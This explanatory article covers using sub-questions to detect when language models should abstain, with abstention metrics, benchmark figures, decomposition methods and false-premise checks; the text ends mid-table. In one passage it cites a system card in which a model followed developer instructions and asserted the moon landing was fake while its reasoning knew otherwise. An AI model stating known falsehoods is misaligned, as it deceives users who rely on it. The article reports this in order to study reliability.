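# Splitting a question into sub-questions to detect when a language model cannot answer reliably

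## What does it mean that a language model cannot answer, and why does it answer anyway?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece by how well it continues the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people now ask them factual questions much as they would ask a search engine. Most of the answers are right, but the wrong ones tend to read the same way. A wrong answer that shows no sign of doubt is called a confident error. One proposed remedy is to split the request into smaller questions, ask the model each one, and withhold or qualify the answer if the model fails on any of them.

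The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots were usually right. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several models gave the correct year for England's last major football trophy on some days and a wrong one on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thought the real problem was that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether the answer was correct, out of date or about something that had not happened yet.

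### Three reasons for having no good answer

Sometimes the model lacks a fact. "Who was the first postmaster of Tobermory, on the Isle of Mull?" is a valid question, and a local archive may well hold the name, but the model's training text may never have contained it. The model also lacks a fact when its knowledge is outdated, as with DeepSeek's answer about the prime minister. In either case, the right response is to say "I don't know" or to search.

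Sometimes the question assumes something false. "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has no answer because she won only two. An assumption built into a question is called a presupposition, and when it is false, the useful response is to correct it.

Sometimes the information needed for an answer is missing from the question or its accompanying documents. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. However much the model knows about veterinary medicine, it has to ask for the weight to work out the dose.

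The Curie question and the dog question are ill-posed requests, meaning they have no proper answer as written. A request that can be read in several ways is also ill-posed. The postmaster question is well-posed, and the problem there lies with the model.

A remedy for one kind of failure often does not work for another. Replying "I don't know" to the Curie question leaves the questioner believing in a third prize. A search for the postmaster may succeed, but a search for the dose will turn up more dosing rules and still no weight. Asking the user for more details about the postmaster gives the problem back to the person who came for help. So a check that returns only "unreliable" is not enough, because the system also needs some indication of what went wrong. Developers already measure these skills separately, at least in part. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less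 sycophancy* (2026) lists among Anthropic's measures whether a model gets facts right or admits ignorance, whether it tells users that a premise is wrong, and whether it invents the contents of files.

Two related behaviours fall outside this subject. One is refusing for safety reasons, when the model could answer but its developer does not want it to. The other is making a false statement that contradicts what the model has learned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, records cases in which Mythos 5.1 followed a developer's instructions and wrote that the moon landing was fake, even though it identified the claim as false in its written reasoning. These were failures of honesty, and better knowledge of its own gaps would not have prevented them.

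### Why the model guesses

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. These documents rarely show someone failing to answer a question. Encyclopaedias leave out what their editors could not find, and forum users who don't know the answer mostly don't reply. A year usually follows a question that begins "In what year", so the model learns to produce one. The answer takes the same form whether the year appeared in a thousand of the documents or is only a plausible guess. The two cases may still differ inside the model, for instance if it spreads probability over many years when it is guessing, but the reader sees a single year in both.

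In a second stage of training, developers reward the model for good answers. If declining to answer earns no more than a mistake, guessing can only raise the model's score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three openly available models for accuracy this way, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The models answered better afterwards, but the training often weakened their confidence signals, which one would want to check before trusting an answer.

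### Measuring what a check catches and what it costs

Instead of guessing, a model can abstain by declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or pointing out what is wrong with the question. A model could avoid every wrong answer by always abstaining, so a fair measure of abstention has to count the correct answers lost as well as the wrong ones prevented.

Suppose a model would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and a check then withholds 25 of those answers. These numbers are invented. Any direct answer to an ill-posed request counts as wrong.

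| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System gives the answer | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| System abstains | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 75%. The precision of abstention is the share of withheld answers that were wrong: 20 of 25, or 80%. Its recall is the share of wrong answers that the system withheld: 20 of 30, or 67%. Among the answers that still reach the user, 10 of 75 are wrong, about 13%, against 30% without the check. Zhang and colleagues call this last figure the risk and show how it depends on the others. If the check leaves the answers themselves unchanged, then

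risk = (original error rate ÷ coverage) − ((1 − coverage) ÷ coverage) × precision,

which for the table gives 0.30/0.75 − (0.25/0.75) × 0.80 = 0.13. Now replace the check with a lottery that withholds 25 answers at random. Precision drops to 30%, the share of wrong answers in the whole set, and the formula returns a risk of 30%, exactly where it started. Yet the user would see about 22 or 23 wrong answers in place of 30. A fall in the number of wrong answers is thus no evidence, taken alone, that a check can tell good answers from bad.

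Zhang and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary models. A cautious model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bolder one answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the cautious model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, compared with 72% and 8% for the bolder one. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the bolder one might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest. A fair comparison requires both models to answer the same share of questions.

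Many checks produce a degree of doubt, and the system designer chooses how much doubt is too much. AUROC measures how well a check separates wrong answers from right ones, regardless of that choice. It is the chance that the check ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also be calculated for the yes-or-no check in the table. With 30 wrong and 70 right answers, there are 2,100 pairs to compare. The check ranks 1,300 pairs correctly, ranks 50 the wrong way round and ties on 750, so its AUROC is about 0.80.

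A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. People often confuse calibration with good ranking, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and states 70% confidence for each. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the 30 wrong answers (AUROC 0.5).

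### How often leading models err when they could abstain

The most useful outside figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions on fields such as law, health, business and software from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The test is closed-book, so models answer from what they learned in training, without documents or search. The net score is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong, so it ranges from −100 to 100 and abstentions add nothing. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right, including abstentions. The invented system in the table would have a net score of 55 and a hallucination rate of 29% (10 out of 35).

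In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, but a net score of only 46. Those two figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave partial answers on about 10%. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer roughly two times out of three. Carbon's figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong, with the remainder withheld or partial. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gives about nine more correct answers than Carbon and seventeen more wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do the user.

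Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the same test, 4%, but it is not in the top three on net score, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. The extreme case is MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that in September 2026 had the lowest rate, 1%, on *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' earlier version of the question set. Press coverage also confuses the measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate, although Carbon's rate is 11%, higher than Argon's. The article also treats Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that leading models remain far from reliable, but most of the gap between 54 and 100 consists of questions that Carbon did not fully answer rather than errors.

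Anthropic's own tests show the same trade-off. On the public part of the earlier question set, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57 out of a maximum of 1, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 43 out of 100 that month, but the two organisations tested different configurations, so their figures do not belong in one ranking. A model can also abstain often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 12.1% wrong answers and 55.2% "unsure" on questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The summary loosely calls this well calibrated, but the two percentages show caution, and showing calibration would require a comparison with the model's stated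 confidence.

Models have improved quickly. Late in 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not peer-reviewed, which found that invented references, a well-known kind of confident error, have almost vanished from new models. But progress is not steady. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's update of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, made its answers shorter and less flattering, but that the new version makes more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still makes fewer errors than the August model.

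When it moved to version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the 22% error rate on the remaining questions is a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary ones. The figures above also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 9 and 17 November.

### Looking for the failure in a part

One error that Full Fact found suggests why smaller questions might help. On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had reached the United Kingdom in small boats in the first half of 2026. The fact-checkers worked out that it had subtracted 2,316 July arrivals from a running total of 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result wrongly included arrivals on that day. Nobody could see this from the answer alone, but asking "Up to what date does the total run?" might have revealed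 it.

A sub-question is a smaller question whose answer the original request needs or assumes. A request's decomposition is the set of its sub-questions and the order in which they depend on one another. For the Curie question, one sub-question is how many Nobel Prizes she won, and a model that answers "two" has contradicted the request. For the dog question, one is what the dog weighs, which the request doesn't include. "Where was the first postmaster of Tobermory born?" is a multi-hop question, which needs several facts in sequence, and each step is a hop. A model that gives a direct answer, answering the whole question at once, can name some Scottish town and sound convincing. If it is asked only who the postmaster was, it has fewer clues for a plausible guess and may admit that it doesn't know.

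The model may also answer a sub-question with an invented name. It tends to guess at sub-questions just as it does at the original question, so an answer assembled from its replies can be as wrong as the direct one. The model can also fail a sub-question when its direct answer was right, and the system then withholds a right answer. The method's value depends on how many of the table's 30 wrong answers it catches and how many of the 70 right ones it withholds.

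## How is a question split into sub-questions, and how well do models do it?

A check can catch errors only in the parts of a request that its sub-questions cover, so the system first has to split the request well. There are four main ways to split a request, and one request may require several.

### Four kinds of split

The most studied way to split a question is by its hops. In *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, Han and Gardent (2025) give an example in which "When did Allied troops land in the region where Semitic Phoenicians settled?" becomes "Where did the Semitic Phoenicians settle?" and "When did allied troops land in #1?", where #1 stands for the answer to the first question. The order matters because nobody can look up the date of the landing without knowing the region. If the model gets the region wrong, its date will usually be wrong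 too.

A question can also be split into sub-questions that check its assumptions. "Why did Iceland leave the European Union?" assumes that Iceland was once a member, so one sub-question is "Was Iceland ever a member of the European Union?" It was not, so the original question has no proper answer. This sub-question only checks whether the original can be answered and adds nothing to the answer itself. Splitting the question into hops would miss the problem, because "When did Iceland leave?" and "What reasons did its government give at the time?" repeat the false assumption.

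A question may also set several criteria for its answer. *Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) includes a request for the political parties that have representatives in both New York and Pennsylvania. One sub-question is which parties have representatives in New York, another is which have them in Pennsylvania, and the last is which parties are on both lists. The system can ask the two state questions in either order, and it can test any proposed answer against each state separately.

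Finally, solving a problem may require certain inputs. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The answer to the sub-question "How many apples does Anna have?" is seven, so the total is twelve. The problem states how many apples Elsa has, and the reader can work out how many Anna has. The request about the dog's medicine doesn't include the dog's weight or any way to work it out.

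### Where the method came from

Researchers were splitting questions before large language models existed, and Han and Gardent mention methods from 2012 that relied on linguistic analysis. In 2020, Wolfson and colleagues gave the task a standard form with BREAK, a dataset of 83,978 decompositions that 64 paid workers wrote for questions about texts, images and databases. Each step in BREAK is a short instruction that performs one of 13 operations, such as filtering a list, counting it or comparing two numbers. A step can use the result of an earlier one, so the steps form a graph whose arrows show which steps depend on which others.

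BREAK's format assumes an ideal database that contains everything the question mentions. This is a sensible way to study what questions mean, but it does not allow for false assumptions. A worker who followed the format would split the Iceland question into steps that all treat the departure as real.

In 2022, three methods got language models to split questions themselves, using a few examples in the prompt, without further training. In Zhou and colleagues' least-to-most prompting, the model lists simpler problems that lead up to the original one and then solves them in order. In self-ask, by Ofir Press and colleagues, the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and decides whether it needs another. Decomposed prompting, by Tushar Khot and colleagues, sends each sub-task to a prompt written for that type of task.

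These methods were meant to produce more right answers. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a version of GPT-3 had to join the last letters of twelve words. It got 74% of lists right with least-to-most prompting, and 32% when it wrote out its reasoning without splitting the task first. Newer models gain much less. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little or no accuracy gain for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, and proposed using decompositions to decide when a model should abstain.

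### One call or several

A system can send a model all the sub-questions in one prompt and get all the answers in one reply, or it can make a separate call for each sub-question. Madhwal and colleagues ran the same decompositions both ways. For the separate calls, a program filled in earlier answers before sending each sub-question, so that "In what city was [answer_1] born?" became "In what city was Albert Einstein born?" The model received neither the original question nor the other steps in these calls. In a final call, the program gave the model the chain of sub-questions and answers and asked it to answer the original question.

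Least-to-most prompting falls between the two, since it makes separate calls but keeps the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. For the apple problem, Zhou and colleagues had the model split and solve the question in one call.

When a model answers all the sub-questions in a single call, it has the whole line of reasoning in context and may give sub-answers that fit a conclusion it was already likely to reach. Separate calls prevent this, but each call lacks the context of the others. For example, if a question is about American states and one step returns "Georgia", a separate call asking for the capital of Georgia may well return "Tbilisi" instead of "Atlanta".

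The results suggest that the lost context matters, at least for strong models on hard questions. On MuSiQue, a set of difficult multi-hop questions, GPT-5.1 got 53.9% right when answering directly, 54.3% in one call and 46.1% step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 52.5% in one call to 45.5% step by step. But Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, did better step by step on the easier Mintaka questions (74.3% against 69.6%), so neither way is best for every model. The two ways also use similar numbers of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Madhwal and colleagues' full check used about 4,700 tokens per question with the one-call run and 4,900 with the step-by-step run, compared with 833 for a direct answer alone.

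A wrong answer early in the chain can make every later answer wrong. Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born, and its direct answer was correct. When the question was split into sub-questions, the model named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and then correctly gave Parkinson's date of birth, so checking only the second sub-answer would not reveal the error. The prompts also told the model always to answer, even when unsure, so it could not abstain when asked for the artist's name. A system meant to detect what the model doesn't know would have to drop that instruction.

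### A worked example with more than one answer

Madhwal and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" Its decomposition has three sub-questions, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. Which countries were the founding members of the European Union?
2. What are their capital cities?
3. Which of those capitals is the northernmost?

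The first has two defensible answers. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands set up the European Communities in the 1950s, and the EU usually calls these six its founders. But the European Union began under that name in November 1993 with twelve members: the original six plus Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom.

The choice between the six and the twelve changes the final answer. Among the six, the northernmost capital is Berlin, at about 52.5° north. Amsterdam is at 52.4°, some 17 kilometres further south, so the answer is Germany. Among the twelve, the northernmost capital is Copenhagen, at 55.7°, so the answer is Denmark. The second sub-question also depends on a date. In the 1950s West Germany's government was in Bonn, at 50.7° north, so with the capitals of that time the answer for the six is the Netherlands. This is the least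 natural of the three readings, because the word "has" in the question suggests today's capitals.

| Founding members | Capitals | Northernmost capital | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six of the 1950s | Today's | Berlin | Germany |
| The six of the 1950s | Those of the 1950s | Amsterdam | Netherlands |
| The twelve of 1993 | Those of 1993 or today's | Copenhagen | Denmark |

A model could know every fact in this table and still give an answer that the user didn't want. The three sub-questions would not reveal this, because the first is a request for a list and the model will supply one. The decomposition needs another sub-question, such as "Does 'founding member' have more than one accepted meaning here?" The system could then give both answers and say which meaning each one is based on. The example that Madhwal and colleagues printed is ambiguous, even though they say they removed ambiguous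 questions from most of their test sets by hand.

Another, smaller flaw in the decomposition is that its last sub-question asks for a city, while the original question asks for a country. In the step-by-step run, the final call can turn "Berlin" into "Germany", but the one-call run ends with "Berlin". A program that compares this with a direct answer of "Germany" might wrongly report a disagreement.

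### How often models get the split right

People split questions well if they have some training. Experts reviewed 500 decompositions from the BREAK dataset and judged 97.4% of them correct. The program that Wolfson and colleagues trained on the dataset got 54% right.

Training a model on more examples of one style did not make it reliable on others. Han and Gardent trained a model on questions generated from templates, and it reproduced the reference decomposition word for word on 87% of new questions from the same source, but on only 1% of questions from MuSiQue and none from BREAK. Exact wording is a strict test, since two good decompositions can use different words, but the structure of the decompositions also differed much more from the references on those two datasets.

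General-purpose models given only a few examples handle unfamiliar questions better. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model from 2024, write decompositions for their six question sets, and inspected 20 from each. They judged 103 of the 120 (85.8%) consistent with the original question and its chain of steps. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 91%, and 20 questions per set are too few to compare the sets. In an automatic comparison over the same six sets, the model's decompositions had about 8% more steps than the reference decompositions.

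An audit with a single pass mark doesn't show what goes wrong. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, separated the parts of the task, using 2,417 MuSiQue questions. The makers of MuSiQue built each question from known sub-questions, so every question has a reference decomposition. Liu and colleagues tested nine models (counting Qwen3-32B twice, with and without its reasoning mode) in three settings:

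- In Setting A, the model received the correct sub-questions with their answers and had to say only which steps depended on which.
- In Setting B, it received the sub-questions and had to answer them, name the paragraphs that supported each answer, and link the steps.
- In Setting C, it received only the original question and some paragraphs, and had to produce everything else itself.

The best models did very well in Setting A. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the complete set of links for 98.6% of questions. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-32B reached 96.1%, while Llama 3.1 70B, with more than twice as many parameters, reached 77.8%. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 39%, partly because it copied the pattern of a bad sample output in the prompt, rather than because of weak reasoning. Its score doubled to 79% when Liu and colleagues changed only that sample.

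In Setting B, GPT-5 linked the steps almost perfectly, but its sub-answers scored 0.47 out of 1, below Llama 3.1 70B's 0.63. The score is based on how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so GPT-5 may have lost some points by wording its answers differently.

Setting C is closest to what a real system has to do, and the models had trouble with longer chains in this setting. The table shows the share of reference sub-questions and the share of links between steps that three of the models recovered.

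| Model | Sub-questions, two hops | Sub-questions, four hops | Links, two hops | Links, four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 92% | 92% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 72% | 82% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 59% | 78% | 34% |

In some three-hop questions, a later step depends on two separate facts. Qwen3-32B found as many of the sub-questions in these as in other three-hop questions, but fewer of the links between sub-questions (48% against 69%).

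For five of the nine models, the most common error in Setting C was leaving out steps, which affected between 21% and 39% of questions. Liu and colleagues found missing steps on about 4% of questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6% for GPT-5, the two strongest models. Both added unnecessary steps more often than they left out needed ones.

These percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating how many decompositions are usable. Liu and colleagues counted a sub-question as recovered when a program rated its meaning close enough to the reference. With a stricter threshold, the average share recovered fell from 84% to 50%. The ranking of the models changed little when other programs did the rating. A sensible decomposition that differs from the reference also loses points. The test was open-book, so the paragraphs may have helped the models see which steps they needed. The prompt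 also suggested two to five sub-questions. The two strongest models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### What a bad split does to a check

Leaving out a necessary sub-question can let errors through, which lowers the recall of abstention. Suppose the decomposition of "Where was the first postmaster of Tobermory born?" never asks who the postmaster was. The model can name the same wrong Scottish town as in its direct answer, and the system accepts the error. Unnecessary sub-questions can make the system withhold correct answers, which lowers the precision of abstention and the system's coverage. For example, if the system also asks when the Tobermory post office opened and the model doesn't know, the system may withhold a correct birthplace.

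A wrong step can make the final answer wrong even when every sub-answer is correct. One BREAK worker had to split a request for institutions that were private and founded after 1990. The worker's steps found the private institutions and the ones founded after 1990, but then merged the two lists instead of keeping only the institutions that appeared on both. Checking the earlier steps one by one would not have revealed the error.

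If a link is missing, the model answers a sub-question without information it needs. For example, if the model is asked when Allied troops landed "in the region" and no region is filled in, it may give the date of the Normandy landings. Liu and colleagues also found that a confidence score computed along the links became less useful when they replaced the correct links with ones a model had produced.

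Wolfson and colleagues measured how much faulty decompositions hurt a system that searched Wikipedia to answer multi-hop questions. Without any decomposition, the system's answers scored 43.3 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. Decompositions written by people raised the score slightly, to 44.6, but the trained program's decompositions lowered it to 37.7. That program was right only about half the time, so current models should do less harm. Even so, if the 120-question audit is typical, a check built on Qwen2.5-72B's decompositions would start from a faulty one for about one question in seven. Madhwal and colleagues' abstention results don't reflect these errors, because they had verified the decompositions by hand.

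A system in use has no reference decomposition to compare with, but it can have several models judge candidate decompositions. Han and Gardent had four small models each split the same question and then rank all four results, and a voting rule picked the winner. On both datasets, the decompositions ranked first least often also led to the fewest correct answers. On BREAK these were Phi-3.5's, which all four models ranked first least often. On MuSiQue they were Gemma 2's, although Gemma 2's decompositions had led to the best answers on BREAK. Weaker models were worse judges, and a vote always produces a winner, even when all the candidates leave out the same step.

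## Can sub-questions expose a false assumption in the request?

A question with a false assumption looks like any other question, and a system that tries to answer it directly will usually find an answer. In January 2021, Google answered "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with Thomas Edison, and Bing answered "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" with 1896. Edison was not a linguist, and Curie did not discover uranium. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) reported both examples in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* and argued that answering with any name or year endorses the false assumption.

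Newer models still leave many false assumptions unchallenged. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested widely used models with questions on health, science and general knowledge that stated their assumptions with varying strength. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were 2–11% more accurate than other models, but they failed to challenge 26–42% of the false assumptions. Their answers also depended on how strongly the question stated the assumption. A sub-question can reduce this effect by asking whether the assumption is true. For example, a model may list reasons if asked why Iceland left the European Union, but is freer to correct the mistake if asked whether Iceland was ever a member.

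A model's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for checking the question's assumptions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that ordinary answer confidence in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters showed whether an attempted answer was right, but not whether the question had a proper answer. On false assumptions from real questions, even signals trained on the models' output scored 0.50 to 0.54, little or no better than guessing. A probe of the models' internal states did much better, but people who use a commercial model through its website cannot see those states.

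### Extract, check, then answer or correct

Kim and colleagues proposed a three-step pipeline. First, a program extracts the question's presuppositions by looking for wording that tends to signal them. For example, "Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone, and "Fred's sister" presupposes that Fred has a sister. Other signals include the word "the", verbs such as "discover", and clauses that begin with "when" or "while". Next, a model compares each presupposition with a Wikipedia article. Finally, the system either answers the question or explains which assumption failed.

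For the lightbulb question, the words "which linguist" produce the presupposition "Some linguist invented the lightbulb." As a sub-question, this is "Did any linguist invent the lightbulb?" The second step finds nothing in the article to support the presupposition and labels it "not verifiable". The system then replies that it cannot answer because it lacks evidence that any linguist invented the lightbulb. If the article had supported the presupposition, the system would then have looked for the linguist's name.

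The label is "not verifiable" rather than "false" because the system has access to only one article, and articles rarely state negatives. Nobody writing about the lightbulb has a reason to mention that no linguist invented it. A model that answers from memory has a similar difficulty. It may recall that Edison and Joseph Swan developed lightbulbs and that neither was a linguist, but it can rule out a linguist only if it treats its list of inventors as complete.

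Five raters compared replies to 100 questions and preferred those that named the failed assumption to a bare "This question is unanswerable". They also preferred these explanations to replies padded with a random sentence on the same topic, so length alone does not explain the result. But people had identified the failed assumptions and written the explanations by hand, so the study measured how useful such explanations are when the check for false assumptions is perfect.

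In the real pipeline, a program extracted 162 presuppositions from 53 questions, and 134 of them (82.7%) were valid. Most of the others were ungrammatical, and ten were claims that the question did not make, such as "'Bachelor' has 'degree'" from "Bachelor's degree". The checking step did worse. The best of seven methods labelled 79% of presuppositions correctly, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 78%. Adding presuppositions and their labels to an existing question-answering system raised its accuracy at spotting unanswerable questions from 69.5% to 70.3%. Kim and colleagues blamed the poor labels for the small gain.

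### From signal words to language models

Signal words miss many of the assumptions that people make. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators used the most upvoted comment under each question to decide whether the question contained a false assumption, and a quarter did. One person asked how any action can happen if there is an equal and opposite reaction to everything. The person wrongly assumed that both forces act on the same object, but no single word in the question signals this. Of the 50 false assumptions that Yu and colleagues sorted by type, only three were claims that something exists, while eleven were false links between facts.

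Some of these assumptions are also debatable. Another person asked how insects survive winter "when they have such a short lifespan". The annotators counted this as a false assumption because some insects live longer, but a helpful answer could just explain how they survive winter. Models of the time found assumptions moderately well but were poor at judging whether they were true, largely because they could not find the right evidence.

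Large language models made the extraction step easier. In *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023), GPT-4 lists a question's presuppositions, writes feedback on them with an instruction for answering, and then answers the question. A manual check found that the questions did assume 391 of the 395 presuppositions GPT-4 listed. GPT-4 therefore rarely invented presuppositions, but the check did not measure how many it missed.

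Listing the question's presuppositions before writing feedback seems to help. On questions with false assumptions, the word overlap between GPT-4's answers and the reference answers rose from 24.8 to 30.0 out of 100 with the full method. When GPT-4 wrote its feedback without this step, the score was 24.7, about the same as without the method.

Han and colleagues also added the presupposition "There is a clear and single answer to the question" to every list. This could have caught the ambiguity in the EU's "founding members". But GPT-4 recognised only 36% of ambiguous questions, compared with 74% of questions with false assumptions.

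GPT-4 wrongly reported a false assumption in 6.6% of normal questions (those whose assumptions are true) and wrongly called another 18.5% ambiguous. Biomedical experts wrote the normal questions, while the questions with false assumptions came from a search engine. GPT-4 may have told the two groups apart partly by subject and style, which would make the 6.6% lower than it would otherwise be.

### When a sub-question inherits the false assumption

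Splitting a question does not remove a false assumption if the sub-questions repeat it, as the hops of the Iceland question do. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) saw this in *If We May De-Presuppose*, where they used language models to check claims. For the claim that a Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928, a model might ask "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" This question assumes both the award and the winner.

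They fix this with a second prompt that rewrites each sub-question as a chain of questions. The first is "Was there an Oscar in 1928?" If there was, the second is whether any Bollywood film won it, and if one did, the third is which one. A "no" to either of the first two questions ends the chain before the model has to name a film.

The Oscar example also shows how such a chain can be too strict. The first ceremony took place in 1929, so the answer to the first sub-question is no. But that ceremony honoured films from 1927 and 1928, and someone who asks which film won the Oscar in 1928 may well mean one of those. A reply that only corrects the date would not help them.

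Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested the method on biomedical claims and on claims from Wikipedia. The model received the evidence and had to decide whether it supported the claim. They report gains of 2–5% over a model that judged the claim without sub-questions. Most of the gain came from using sub-questions of any kind. Removing the presuppositions from the sub-questions added 0 to 1.3 percentage points on the full biomedical set, and 1.3 to 3.5 points for a stronger model, o4-mini, on a sample of 300 biomedical claims. On the Wikipedia claims, removing them lowered accuracy in four of six comparisons, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

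o4-mini also judged claims more accurately when it used the sub-questions only as a guide. When it had to write out an answer to each one before judging the claim, its accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. Roy Dipta and Ferraro suspect that mistakes in the written answers caused errors in the final judgement. The same problem could affect any check that relies on sub-answers, and it arose here even though the model had been given the evidence.

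The rewriting may also leave presuppositions in the new questions. Nobody checked for them by hand, and one printed example suggests that some remained. Its list includes a question about whether there is a reduction in the release of renin, a kidney enzyme, but also includes "What is the cause of the reduction", which assumes that there is one.

### Catching more false assumptions, rejecting more true ones

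Researchers have mostly judged these methods by how many false assumptions they catch. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, also measured what happens to normal questions. They used four question sets:

- Cancer-Myth has questions about cancer that a language model wrote from common myths and physicians checked.
- (QA)² has real search-engine queries.
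- Syn-QA² has artificial pairs of normal and false questions, made by swapping names in a database. One asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.
- CREPE has the Reddit questions described above.

They compared direct answers with several remedies. One prompt told the model to look for errors before answering. Another asked the model to say yes or no to whether the question contained false assumptions, then either answer it or explain what was wrong. Three methods, including PreWoMe, extracted the question's presuppositions and checked them. The others used automatically improved prompts, switched off selected parts of the model's network, or trained the model further. The models were Gemini 3 Flash and four open models of around 8 billion parameters, some of them given retrieved documents.

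Methods that caught more false assumptions almost always challenged more normal questions too. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash without documents, scored on whole answers. Each cell gives the share of false-assumption questions where the answer accepted or ignored the false assumption, followed by the share of normal questions where the answer mainly disputed the question. Lower is better for both.

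| Question set | Direct answer | Extract and check | One yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 69% / 0% | 41% / 32% | 6% / 95% |
| (QA)² | 15% / 2% | 11% / 8% | 3% / 86% |
| Syn-QA² | 24% / 8% | 7% / 27% | 11% / 50% |
| CREPE | 26% / 0% | 23% / 4% | 13% / 60% |

Asking the model a single yes-or-no question caught nearly all the false assumptions about cancer, but it also led the model to dispute nearly every normal question. Checking presuppositions one by one caused far fewer of these mistaken objections, which favours decomposition. However, on the two sets of natural questions, (QA)² and CREPE, checking them one by one caught few false assumptions that the direct answer had missed.

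Gemini 3 Flash also judged the answers, and a different Gemini model, or the same one in a different role, could have graded them differently. Wang and colleagues compared its grades with those of three graduate students on every set except Cancer-Myth, and it passed their test for replacing a human grader. The grades for normal questions have a larger limitation because they record only whether the answer disputed the question, so a wrong answer that doesn't dispute it gets full marks. The second figures therefore measure false alarms but not other confident errors.

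To find the cause of the false alarms, Wang and colleagues tested the checking step alone. They gave the models presuppositions that people had already extracted and asked for one word, "true" or "false". The unit here is a single presupposition. Without documents, Gemini 3 Flash performed as follows:

| | False presuppositions it rejected | True presuppositions it accepted |
|---|---|---|
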